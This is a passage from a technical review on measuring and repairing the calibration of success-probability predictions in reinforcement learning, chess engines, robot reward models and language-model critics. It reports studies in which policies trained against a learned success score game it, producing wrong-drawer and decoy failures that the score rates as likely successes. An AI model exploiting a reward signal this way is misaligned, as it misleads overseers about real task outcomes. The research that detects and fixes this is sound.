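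Suppose a team records 100 attempts of 500 steps each and compares the success forecast at every step with the final outcome. This gives 50,000 forecasts but only 100 outcomes. If 60 attempts succeed, the 95% range for the true success rate is about 50% to 70%. Treating every forecast as a separate test would wrongly narrow that range to 59.6% to 60.4%. One attempt can also dominate a bin of similar forecasts. If a robot gets stuck for 400 steps with a forecast of 30% and then fails, it adds 400 copies of the same failure to one bin.

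*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate Brier score for each moment, so each attempt counts once per score. To compare attempts of different lengths, it reports the score at fractions of each attempt's length, such as halfway through. This is misleading if successful attempts stop early, as they do in the paper's simulated tasks. Suppose 60% of attempts succeed at step 20 and the rest run until a time limit at step 100, with no earlier sign of which will succeed. A perfect head outputs 60% until step 20 and 0% afterwards. At the halfway point, it outputs 60% for the successes, which are at step 10, and 0% for the failures, which are at step 50. Every attempt given 60% succeeds, so the perfect head looks badly underconfident. Comparing all attempts at step 10 avoids this, because it doesn't depend on when each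 attempt ends.

Sharing one outcome among all the plays in a game also affects training. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, simulated a simplified version of American football in which the ball moves left or right at random, so they could calculate every true win probability. A model trained on 4,101 games of 56 plays each was only as accurate as one trained on 56% as many plays with independent outcomes. The effective sample isn't much smaller because a game passes through any exact combination of time, score and position only once, so the results behind each estimate come from different games. Training on every play was much better than training on one per game.

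False confidence was the bigger danger. Brill and colleagues refitted the model to many resampled versions of the data to get ranges that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time. When they resampled individual plays, the ranges contained it only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, and also resampling plays within each game raised it to 76%. To reach 90%, they had to cut the number of games drawn to about a third, which widened the average range to 6.3 percentage points. They could find that setting only because they knew the true probabilities, which nobody knows for a real robot. Even with that setting, the ranges contained the true probability only around 85% of the time when it was near 30% or 70%.

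### A test that needs no bins

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a check that uses only how much a forecast moves. An undiscounted success forecast starts at p and ends at 0 or 1 when the outcome is known. If the forecasts are correct, the squared changes from start to end must add up to p(1 − p) on average.

The proof relies on the property that eVTA0's training also uses, that a correct prediction averages to its own next value. If the forecast moves from p to p′, that property gives:

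average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p²

When the steps are added, everything cancels except the average of the squared last forecast, minus the square of the first forecast. The last forecast is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its average is p. The sum is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p).

From state A, the total should average 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecast first moves to 70% or 50%, equally often, that change contributes 0.01, and the later changes contribute the other 0.23 on average, however many steps they take.

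To run the test, an engineer subtracts p(1 − p) from each attempt's total and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. Too much movement suggests overconfidence or overreaction. For example, a head that always outputs 90% for a robot that succeeds 60% of the time has an average total of 0.33, when it should be 0.09. Too little movement suggests excessive caution. A head that always outputs 60% for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time has an average total of 0.18, when it should be 0.24. One attempt is rarely enough to show that a head is miscalibrated. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when a correct forecast starts at 50%, its total exceeds 2.69 less than 5% of the time, so under this limit a single total would have to be more than ten times the expected 0.25 to count as evidence at the 5% level.

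The test can miss uninformative or wrong forecasts. A head that always outputs 60% for a robot that succeeds 60% of the time passes, because the squared final jump alone averages 0.24. The test also can't detect errors when the forecast is exactly 50%. A head that always outputs 50% passes even if the robot never fails, since the squared final jump is 0.25 either way. Comparing the average first forecast with the success rate would catch that error. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses a related check, based on the fact that the current forecast shouldn't predict the direction of the next change.

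Flicker, or random noise in each reading, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points adds about 0.4 to the total movement over 500 steps, more than the 0.24 expected at A. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that such noise can make a rational forecaster appear to overreact. Using every fiftieth reading cuts the extra movement to less than 0.01. The test stays valid because a correct forecast equals the expected value of the forecast 50 steps later. Augenblick and Rabin add that if the large random swings are in the forecast itself, and not just in its measurement, the test should reject it.

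### Agreement with the next prediction is weaker evidence

Most of these checks need to know what finally happened, but recordings sometimes stop before that, and some tasks never end. Engineers can then compare each prediction with its own TD target, the reward plus the discounted next prediction. The average gap for a state is its Bellman error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how little a small gap proves:

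Bellman error now = value error now − γ × (average value error at the next step)

Value error is the difference between the predicted value and the true value. If a critic's predictions are all 1 too high and γ is 0.99, the errors at consecutive states nearly cancel, so the Bellman error is only 0.01. A critic that is off by 1 in random directions has a Bellman error of around 1, although its predictions are no further from the true values. With this γ, when the average Bellman error is 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

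Missing data makes the problem worse. Suppose a success head outputs 95% throughout every recording, and every recording stops before the cup arrives or falls. Each prediction matches the next one perfectly, whatever the robot's real chance of success. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when relevant steps are missing, infinitely many wrong value functions can have zero Bellman error on the recorded data. In their tests, training a critic to directly minimise Bellman error gave lower Bellman errors but higher value errors than a standard TD-style method.

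#### Bellman calibration

A less demanding condition is Bellman calibration, which van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply to groups of states with the same prediction:

v(S) = average of R + γv(S′) over all states with that value of v(S)

If a critic outputs 6 for many different states, the targets for those states must average 6. Individual states can still be wrong.

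Forecasts can pass the Bellman check and still be wrong about final outcomes, even on average across a whole group. In the example where the camera can't see the grip near the table, the robot succeeds from there 90% of the time with a firm grip and 50% with a loose one. If both grips are equally common there, the correct average forecast is 70%. If a robot that starts with a loose grip drops the cup on the way one time in ten, the next-step target for that start is 0.9 × 70% = 63%, so a forecast of 63% passes the check. The true chance is 0.9 × 50% = 45%, and only final outcomes would reveal the error. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore call the condition a minimal requirement, not a guarantee of accuracy.

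#### Repairing the predictions

Their repair leaves the original predictor alone and learns a correction to its output:

1. Collect recorded steps that the predictor did not train on.
2. Sort them into bins by the original prediction.
3. For each step, calculate the reward plus γ times the current corrected prediction for the next state.
4. Set each bin's corrected prediction to the average of its targets.
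5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new predictions and the same bins.

Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9. The true value is 10, but the critic outputs 6. The first round gives 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the second gives 6.76. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 20 rounds the prediction is about 9.5.

If the recordings come from a different policy, the method corrects the targets using the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities and a learned model of the target. The bin averages are correct if either the ratio or the model is accurate. Van der Laan and Kallus recommend choosing the bins by running isotonic regression once, then keeping them fixed. Rerunning it every round could change the bins, and their guarantee about value error would no longer apply.

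With B bins and n steps, the Bellman calibration error provably shrinks roughly in proportion to √(B/n), apart from a slowly growing factor and any errors in the corrections. This holds even if the original network could never represent the true values. The bound on value error is much looser. It adds the calibration error to the error of the best possible relabelling of the original outputs, then multiplies the sum by at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. There is no bound when γ = 1, so the theory doesn't cover an undiscounted success head. The proofs also assume independent steps, but 500 steps from one episode are not independent. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, the recommended version reduced Bellman calibration error by about a fifth but barely changed the error in the policies' estimated returns.

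#### Choosing a correction

If final outcomes are available, simpler methods can use them directly. Temperature scaling multiplies the input to the head's sigmoid by a constant, and the version that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe also adds a constant. In the cup table, multiplying by 0.63 correctly changes 90% to 80% and 10% to 20%, but it also lowers the 60% prediction, which was already correct, to 56%. Isotonic regression would correct the 90% and 10% predictions and leave the 60% unchanged.

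| Method | What it learns from | Shape of the correction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Final outcomes | One smooth curve with one or two settings | Can't fix errors of a different shape |
| Isotonic regression | Final outcomes | Any rising staircase | Needs more attempts, or it fits chance |
| Iterated Bellman calibration | Next-step targets | A separate value for each bin | Can keep errors that only outcomes reveal |

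Isotonic regression is the natural choice for calibrating a success head when there are plenty of finished attempts, and temperature scaling is safer when there are only a few dozen. Bellman calibration is for long or endless tasks where full returns are scarce. None of these methods can separate two states if the original head gave them the same number, so a head that predicts 50% for every state will still give every state the same prediction after calibration.

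### Where the errors come from

A correction fitted to a calibration error stops working when the error changes, so it helps to know the cause. Whether the predictions are too high or too low is often a clue.

**Bootstrapping from wrong predictions** biases the output towards its initial value. If a head's predictions begin at zero, they stay too low far from the table until training has propagated success back to those states. If they begin near 50%, they are too high in bad situations and too low in good ones. The loss can also produce this second pattern. *Start Classifying* (2026) found it in a language-model critic trained with squared error, while a critic that predicted probabilities over bins was much closer to the truth. Comparing forecasts with final outcomes at several distances from the table would expose the bootstrapping error, since it should grow with distance.

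**A changed policy** makes old predictions too low if the robot has improved, as the carrot-picking robot did, and too high if it has got worse. A head that is calibrated on old recordings but not on new attempts with the current policy is a sign of this problem. A small amount of new data may be enough to fix it. When van der Laan and Kallus changed the rewards in a simulation, recalibrating on a small recent sample cut the squared value error by more than a third.

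A forecast trained on **off-policy data** reflects the skill of whoever produced the data. It will be too high for a robot that is clumsier than the human operators in the recordings, and too low if the recordings are full of random exploration. Reweighting the data removes this bias in principle but adds noise. If the robot takes an action 90% of the time and the recorded policy took it 1% of the time, each recorded example of that action counts 90 times, and one lucky success can dominate the estimate. Van der Laan and Kallus cap the weights at 20 in their simulations, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. It is a warning sign if a handful of steps have most of the total weight, but the only conclusive test is to run the robot's own policy.

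**Unfamiliar states and opponents** can make the forecast too high or too low. The head's forecast for a new situation tends to match its forecast for the most similar one in its training data. It will therefore be too high for a wet glass that looks like a dry mug, or for a game against a stronger player than any it trained on, and too low against a beginner. A random split of the recorded steps won't show this, because nearly identical steps from the same attempt end up in both halves. A better test holds out whole objects, rooms, tasks or opponents. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues hold out tasks, and most of the trained predictors score worse on the unfamiliar ones.

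**A flawed success label** is the hardest error to notice, because the head can be perfectly calibrated against the wrong label. If the detector counts half-empty cups as deliveries, the forecast will be too high for anyone who wants a full one, and if it counts interrupted attempts as failures, the forecast will be too low. Random mistakes pull forecasts towards the middle. When the detector is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, a true 90% becomes 82% and a true 10% becomes 18%. Every test in this section would pass if it used the same labels, so someone has to watch a random sample of attempts and judge them independently.

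### Picking the highest estimate

When an option is chosen because it has the highest of many noisy estimates, that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose ten routes each have a 60% chance of success, and the head's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 68% with these ten routes and 72.5% with 100. OpenAI Five's drafting program was susceptible to this error.

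Overestimation can build up during training. If the TD target always uses the highest estimate among the next actions, each update passes an inflated value back to the previous step, where the program again picks the highest estimate.

A head's predictions may be well calibrated across all routes but too high for the routes the robot chooses, so engineers should check the chosen routes separately. It can help to use one head to pick the route and a second head, trained on different attempts, to make the forecast. The second head's random errors did not affect the choice, so they are as likely to be low as high.

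People can make a similar mistake when they look back at a failure. If the display once read 90% and the robot then dropped the cup, the forecast seems to have been badly wrong. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, calculate how often this should happen with perfect forecasts. Suppose the forecast starts at 60% and moves in small steps. It must average 60%, so two thirds of attempts reach 90% at some point (0.6/0.9). One in ten of those then fails, which is 6.7% of all attempts. Since 40% of attempts fail, one failure in six will have had a forecast of 90% along the way. In general, for a starting forecast p and a peak of at least x, the share of failures is:

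p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x

If the forecast moves in jumps, the share of failures preceded by a 90% forecast can be lower but not higher. A single recording of a 90% forecast before a failure is therefore weak evidence that the head is miscalibrated, but a head that reached 90% before a third of its failures would be overconfident.

An engineer can also avoid the problem by choosing the moment without looking ahead, such as the first time each attempt's forecast reaches 90%. If the forecasts at those moments average 92%, then 92% of those attempts should succeed.

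## Measured accuracy and calibration in games, robots and language models

Predicted success probabilities can be 30 percentage points too high even when they rank every success above every failure or rise smoothly through a video of a successful attempt. Many published tests measure only ranking or smoothness. The largest comparison of predicted probabilities with results comes from chess, where programs can play millions of games. Language models also provide good evidence, because they can attempt thousands of questions with checkable answers, but the evidence from robots is more limited.

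### Stockfish's win probabilities

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rates each position with an internal score that has no natural unit. In 2020 its developers added a formula that converts the score into chances of winning, drawing and losing. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533*, based the formula on a few million games between test versions of the program. The formula's win rates match those games "rather closely", especially between 5% and 95%. This is evidence of calibration, although the formula was checked against the same games used to fit it. The match is unlikely to be due to chance, because there were so many games and so few numbers to fit.

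Chess programs report advantages in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, but the scores from Stockfish's neural network no longer correspond to the value of a pawn. VandeVondele (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, used the formula to rescale them so that 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning.

A conversion like this works only if a higher score means a higher chance of success. The cup robot's shaped critic fails this condition because its output is higher at A than at B, although success is less likely from A, so no increasing curve could convert both outputs to the correct probabilities.

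Stockfish's developers have to refit the curve as the program changes. The internal score that counts as 100 centipawns rose only from 372 to 377 in March 2025 (NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054*, 2025), but it fell from 385 to 304 in September 2026 (NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, 2026). The new curve gives a 50% chance of winning to a position that the old scale showed as about 78 centipawns. If the old curve was as steep as the one from 2025, it gave that position a chance of only about 24%. The September refit used 109 million positions from 2 million games, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

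All these figures are for games Stockfish played against itself with a long time limit. Under the instructions in Stockfish's *WDL model*, developers collect games between engines for each update. In the 2026 fit, positions with a score of zero and most of the pieces still on the board ended in a draw 98% of the time. Two amateurs playing from the same position are far less likely to draw.

Games between people require a separate curve. According to a forum post on the chess site Lichess, the site bases its curve on games its users play. Leela Chess Zero, another strong program, lets users enter a player's rating, and in a second Lichess post someone sets it to 2300. Checking the adjusted probabilities would require comparing them with the results of players at that rating.

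### Robots: recognising success at the end of an attempt

Wu and colleagues compared eVTA0, their success-probability model, with methods that estimate progress, meaning how much of the task has been completed in a video. These included Robometer, a general reward model for robots, and a method that prompted GPT-5 to estimate progress from video frames.

The test used 400 attempts from each of two collections of simulated tasks, LIBERO (201 successes) and MetaWorld (230 successes). The squared error in the table compares each model's last prediction with the outcome. The ranking score is 1 if every success gets a higher prediction than every failure, and 0 if the order is no better than chance.

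| Predictor | LIBERO, squared error | LIBERO, ranking | MetaWorld, squared error | MetaWorld, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eVTA0 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Robometer, with extra training on these tasks | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Robometer as released | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 judging progress | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

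eVTA0 ranked the successful attempt above the failed one in about 99% of pairs on LIBERO and 97% on MetaWorld. Its squared error is also low, but that figure mixes calibration with resolution and covers only the last moment of each attempt, when the camera usually shows whether the task is done. A model that was always certain, and wrong in 6 attempts out of 100, would also have a squared error of 0.06. The results show that eVTA0 recognises success well, but not whether attempts it rates at 60% halfway through succeed about 60% of the time.

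GPT-5 did worse than a constant prediction of 50%, partly because progress differs from the chance of success. For example, a robot that drops the cup just short of the table has covered nearly all the distance but has no chance of succeeding.

eVTA0 also had an advantage in its training data, which came from 1,600 attempts by the same policy that produced the test attempts. Robometer's extra training used 400 expert demonstrations and 452 failures created by disturbing the actions in demonstrations. Part of the gap may therefore come from the data rather than the choice to predict success.

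Two other tests measured only how consistently predictions rose or fell over a video. On expert demonstrations from LIBERO, the further-trained Robometer's predictions rose more consistently than eVTA0's (0.98 against 0.84, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers played the videos backwards, eVTA0's predictions fell more consistently (0.77 against 0.61). Neither test measures calibration. No policy produced the reversed videos, so there is no true success rate to compare the predictions with.

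#### Against an ordinary critic with the same target

Wu and colleagues also compared eVTA0 with the critic of a policy they trained with PPO. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the critic had the same target as eVTA0. On one group of LIBERO tasks, eVTA0 did better than the critic on squared error, ranking and both tests of the curve's shape.

This test comes closest of the robot tests to comparing a critic with a separate readout, but it is a single run. The critic learned from 1,280 attempts while the policy was changing, whereas eVTA0 trained separately on a larger set of recorded attempts. The result suggests that an ordinary critic can be a poor indicator of success even without shaping, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the separate training and how much from the additional data.

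### When a policy trains against the predictor

Training a policy to raise a predictor's output is a harder test of the predictor. Wu and colleagues found that using Robometer as the reward lowered a policy's success rate on LIBERO's long tasks by 13.8 percentage points. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem that is easier to miss than such a drop, because the success rate goes up.

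A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and sometimes it opened the upper drawer instead. The reward was Robometer's probability of success at the end of the attempt. Luo and colleagues trained the policy five times from the same starting point and tested it on 512 starting situations. For comparison, they trained it on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

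| Reward used in training | Success rate | Wrong drawer opened instead | Robometer's average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 32% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 46% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 38% |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate by about 10 points, but also raised wrong-drawer failures by about 11 points. Training on the simulator's record raised the success rate by 14 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

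On average, Robometer's predictions were 15 points too high before the policy was trained. The gap grew to about 18 points when the policy trained on Robometer and shrank to about 7 when it trained on the simulator's record.

A standard accuracy check would have given little warning. Before training, Robometer scored the success above the failure in 85% of pairs, but in only 54% of pairs where the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, barely better than guessing. The overall figure was high because wrong-drawer attempts made up only about a sixth of failures. In most of the others the robot achieved little, and Robometer's scores separated them easily from successes.

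#### Why both outcomes grow

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy. In the ideal case, the result is:

new frequency of an attempt ∝ old frequency × e^(score/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Successes and wrong drawers therefore both become more common, at nearly the same relative rate, and the remaining failures become less common. Wrong drawers can increase this way even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than attempts that get nowhere.

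With a weak penalty, the highest-scoring type of outcome comes to dominate. In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that determined its movements. With one of the two training methods, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and success fell in both runs.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that engineers can run before training. They label a few hundred attempts by the original policy, score them, and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they would replace. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube beside a similar decoy. Robometer gave decoy stacks the higher average score, and training raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%.

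They also found a fix for simulated training. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and Robometer scores the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. With this reward, success rose to 31% and wrong-drawer failures stayed at 16%.

The problem also appeared on a physical robot arm. Policies trained in simulation with Robometer as the reward opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 10% of 120 trials for policies whose reward came from the simulator's record.

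The same could happen with a readout head if engineers also use its output as a reward or to choose actions. A person watching the display would then see high predictions during the failures the policy had learned to produce.

### Language-model critics as success estimates

When engineers train a language model on questions with known answers, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without shaping or discounting, the ordinary critic has the same target as a success-probability head. It predicts how often the model will reach a correct answer, given the question and what the model has written so far. These critics show how accurate success estimates can be without shaping.

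#### Before the model starts to answer

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained language models to decide when to use a search engine or write code for a calculation. The critic's prediction at the start of a question is meant to reflect whether the model will get it right. For a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the expected calibration error (ECE) depended heavily on how the critic was prepared:

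- 0.043 after preparation on carefully selected attempts
- 0.137 after the same number of training steps on random attempts
- 0.238 with no separate preparation

Kumar and colleagues first had the model try each question five times without tools, and sorted the questions by whether it ever succeeded. They then had it attempt each question once with tools forbidden and once with tools required. This produced 32,000 attempts at both easy and hard questions.

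These figures measure calibration, but 0.238 is a weak baseline because the unprepared critic had learned almost nothing. It distinguished questions the model could answer unaided from the rest only 54% of the time, close to guessing. The comparison between selected and random attempts is more informative. The critic trained on selected attempts put the two kinds of question in the right order 93% of the time. The critic trained on random attempts did so 72% of the time, and its predictions stayed too close to the average.

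The predictions also depended on the model's ability. For one question, the critic of a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, started at 0.32, while the larger model's critic started at 0.71. The prediction rose 79% of the time after the model extracted the right information from a search result, and fell 72% of the time when the model lost an answer that the search had found. The prediction therefore usually moved in the right direction, but these figures don't measure whether it moved by the right amount.

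#### Checking predictions with repeated continuations

Calibration tests average over many attempts, so they can't show how far off a prediction is for a single situation. Language models allow a direct check because they can restart from the same text as often as needed. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) cut solutions to 1,024 maths problems into 14,190 partial solutions. They had the model finish each one 16 times and estimated the true chance of success from the share of correct answers.

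An ordinary critic had a mean squared error of 0.0666 against these success rates. A generative critic, which writes out its reasoning about the partial solution before giving a score from 0 to 10, had an error of 0.0531.

Some of this error comes from estimating each success rate from only sixteen continuations, which adds at most 0.25/16, or about 0.016, to the squared error. Allowing for that, the typical error was between 19 and 23 percentage points for the generative critic and between 23 and 26 for the ordinary one. Either critic could still be well calibrated if its errors cancelled out among partial solutions with the same prediction, but a person reading a single prediction would often be misled by 20 points.

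The ordinary critic's error was similar from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and varied a lot between repeated training runs, whereas the generative critic improved with size. GPT-5's general ability wasn't enough for accurate predictions either. Without special training, it had an error of 0.129 even when the prompt stated the size and average success rate of the model it was judging. Shan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's lack of knowledge about what this particular, much weaker model can do.

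The critics were less impressive at choosing between possible next steps:

| Number of options | Ordinary critic picks the best | Generative critic picks the best | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 71% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 49% | 25% |
| 8 | 20% | 33% | 12.5% |

This measures how well the critic ranks options. Even a perfect critic would score below 100%, because the researchers estimated each option's true value from 32 continuations, and those estimates can easily reverse the order of options that differ by only a few points.

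Errors on different sets of problems are hard to compare. The generative critic's error was 0.025 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, less than half its error on the kind of problem it had trained on. This is probably because the model fails most of the competition problems, so a prediction near zero is usually close to the truth. It is safer to compare critics on the same problems, where the generative critic's error was about half the ordinary critic's.

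#### Good on maths, poor on facts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested the critic of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on maths. They read the critic's prediction at the last word of each answer, so it judged complete answers. Its smoothed ECE was 0.042, 0.061 and 0.070 on three sets of competition-style problems.

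The model's stated confidence was a much less reliable guide than the critic to how likely an answer was to be right. After ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.560 on the hardest of the three sets, compared with 0.061 for the critic.

The critic's calibration did not carry over to a different subject. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model got 3% of the answers right and the critic's calibration error was 0.665, which implies an average prediction of around 70%. The critic's ranking of answers held up better than its calibration. It gave correct answers a higher prediction than wrong ones in 73% of pairs, down from 88% on the hardest maths set.

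#### The prediction can fall long after the mistake

Wu, Liu and colleagues also found that, within a solution, the critic's prediction fell when the model identified a contradiction and rose when it verified a conclusion. The prediction didn't fall at the earlier step that caused the contradiction, or rise at the steps that led to the conclusion. If a model makes a sign error in line 3 and identifies an impossible result in line 9, the displayed prediction may stay high until line 9. This evidence is qualitative, and the paper illustrates it with two samples.

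They explain that the critic predicts whether the final answer will be right rather than judging the current step. That can only be part of the reason, since a mistake usually also makes a correct final answer less likely. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured this effect on another model's failed solutions to hard maths problems, using a separate judge to mark the first wrong step in each. The model reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when it restarted just before that step and 6.9% of the time when it restarted just after. Whether it restarted before or after a randomly chosen step made no difference.

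A perfect success prediction would therefore have dropped by about half at the marked step. A critic whose prediction drops only at the contradiction did not detect the mistake when it occurred. It can still be calibrated on average, because solutions that look equally good at line 3 include both sound and flawed ones. Writing out its reasoning may help a critic detect such mistakes. In one hand-picked example from Shan and colleagues, the generative critic's prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.1 at the step where the model wrongly rejected a valid solution.

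#### A judge that stayed calibrated during training

Robometer's errors grew when a policy trained against it, but that doesn't happen to every predictor. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company that built the model they tested, trained a small language model with a judge's probability as the reward. The judge reads a finished answer and estimates the chance that it is correct, so it is not a value head. Before training, they adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

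Across 25,600 answers sampled from the policy as it trained, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074. A second judge, which used the same underlying model but took its predictions from the model's ordinary word probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141. The first judge's average prediction stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true success rate for all 100 training steps, so the policy was not learning to make it overestimate success.

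The result was worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original model mostly failed. The judge predicted an average 28% chance that an answer was correct, but only 17% were. It classified 65% of the correct answers as correct, along with 9 to 10% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were so common, fewer than 60% of the answers it classified as correct were right. The adjustment had used problems of mixed difficulty, and the researchers suggest repeating it with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

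### What went with good calibration

The well-calibrated predictors had been trained or adjusted on outcomes from situations much like those in the test. Stockfish's developers refit their curve to the program's latest games, and the maths critic learned from the model's own maths answers. Large errors appeared when the subject or difficulty changed, or when the policy began to produce more failures that looked like successes. Kumar and colleagues' critic was well calibrated even before the model had written a word, so predictions made early in an attempt can be calibrated too.

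These patterns come mostly from comparing separate studies, which used different tasks and different measures of error. An ECE of 0.06 and a squared error of 0.06 measure different things, so the figures can't show whether robots or language models have the better predictors. The evidence for choosing training examples carefully is stronger, because Kumar and colleagues changed the examples while keeping the number of training steps the same.

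Neither robot study checks whether predictions made halfway through an attempt match the success rate from that point. Repeated continuations could estimate that rate in a robot simulator, as they do for text, if the simulator can save and restore its state.

None of these studies compares a readout head with a shaped critic in the same agent. Wu and colleagues compared eVTA0 with an unshaped critic, and Cruz and colleagues tested the P-table without shaping terms. The case for a separate head in a shaped agent therefore rests on the arithmetic of returns and on tests of each part alone.

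Engineers could test whether a success-probability head is needed by training one agent on a shaped reward, with the head behind a stop-gradient. They would then save a thousand situations from separate attempts, run the final policy 16 times from each, and compare the success rates with the head's predictions. They would make the same comparison for the shaped critic after converting its output to a probability with isotonic regression, fitted to other attempts. If the converted critic predicted success as well as the head, they could omit the head, as Stockfish's developers do.

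## What people gain from reading these predictions

People who know little about machine learning find a probability of success far more useful than a Q-value as an explanation of a robot's action. There is less evidence that such numbers help people predict what an agent will do or decide when to take over from it. In one set of tests, software that acted on accurate warnings of failure caused more failures than it prevented.

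### The 2022 trial

Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. They excluded those who finished in under five minutes, which left 183. The survey covered four scenarios: a robot crossing a square island, the six-room building, the sorting arm, and a video of a real Nao robot (a small humanoid) repeating the six-room task.

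Each scenario had two situations. People saw the robot before and after an action, then a question about the action and the robot's answer. The survey randomly showed one of two kinds of answer. When the robot moved right in the six-room building, some people read that the action had a Q-value of 0.621, and others read that it had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. People rated each answer from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

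| Group | People | Average rating for Q-values | Average rating for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 84 | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| Experts | 22 | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The groups are based on self-rated machine learning expertise, with non-experts at 0 to 2 and experts at 8 to 10. The other 77 people rated themselves in between.

The significance test compared the average ratings with 5, the midpoint of the scale, not with each other. This hardly matters for the main result, because in all eight situations the Q-value answers averaged below 5 and the probability answers above it. It matters more for the 22 experts, who rated both kinds above 5. They preferred probabilities by only about one point, and the trial didn't test whether that difference was significant.

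The probability answer also mentioned the table, whereas the Q-value answer used a technical term and left out the goal, so people might have given a high rating to any plain sentence about reaching the table. Non-experts also preferred answers that compared two actions (7.88, against 7.25 for probability answers about one action), but the two kinds of answer came from different situations, which could explain the difference.

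The ratings also did not depend on the probabilities being correct. Some of the numbers people preferred, including the 89.7%, came from the logarithmic conversion and may not match how often the robot succeeds. Participants saw one action at a time and could not check. They were also never asked to use the explanations, for example to predict the robot's next move, and Cruz and colleagues say their study did not evaluate trust. The trial shows that non-experts like this kind of explanation, which is a reason to test whether it helps them.

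### Explanations that people have to use

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 people with no training in AI to predict an agent's choices in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects. People guessed which one, then saw the agent's choice. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

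One group saw reward bars, which split each action value into six predictions, such as the points the agent expected to gain from destroying enemy forts or lose by damaging friendly ones. Another group saw maps of the parts of the game that most affected the agent's predictions. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw neither.

People who had seen reward bars described the agent's method significantly better than people who had not. Eight of them noticed a flaw that nobody else did: the agent predicted large penalties for hitting its own side even when it attacked enemies. It had learned these predictions from random exploratory moves, which sometimes did hit friendly units but had since stopped.

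The bars did not reliably help people predict the agent's choices. On one decision, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong, because the choice depended on the agent's own health. On three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Those with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. No group's predictions improved over the session.

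*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) found a clearer gap between ratings and performance. The study showed 60 people crashes by a simulated car. Half learned which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the rest learned only which action to change. Everyone then diagnosed nine new crashes without help.

The fuller explanations made almost no difference to how well people answered. People who saw them identified the right action in 42.59% of cases, against 42.22% for the other group, a difference of one answer in 270 with 30 people in each group. They found a way to prevent the crash in 17.03% of cases, against 18.5% for the other group. Yet they rated their explanations as significantly more useful and reported more confidence in their understanding of the car.

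Both groups received some explanation, so the study can't show whether an explanation is better than none. It also didn't use probabilities of success. But it shows that people can value an explanation and feel more confident without performing any better, so we can't treat the 7.56 in the 2022 trial as a measure of performance.

### Deciding whether to rely on a robot

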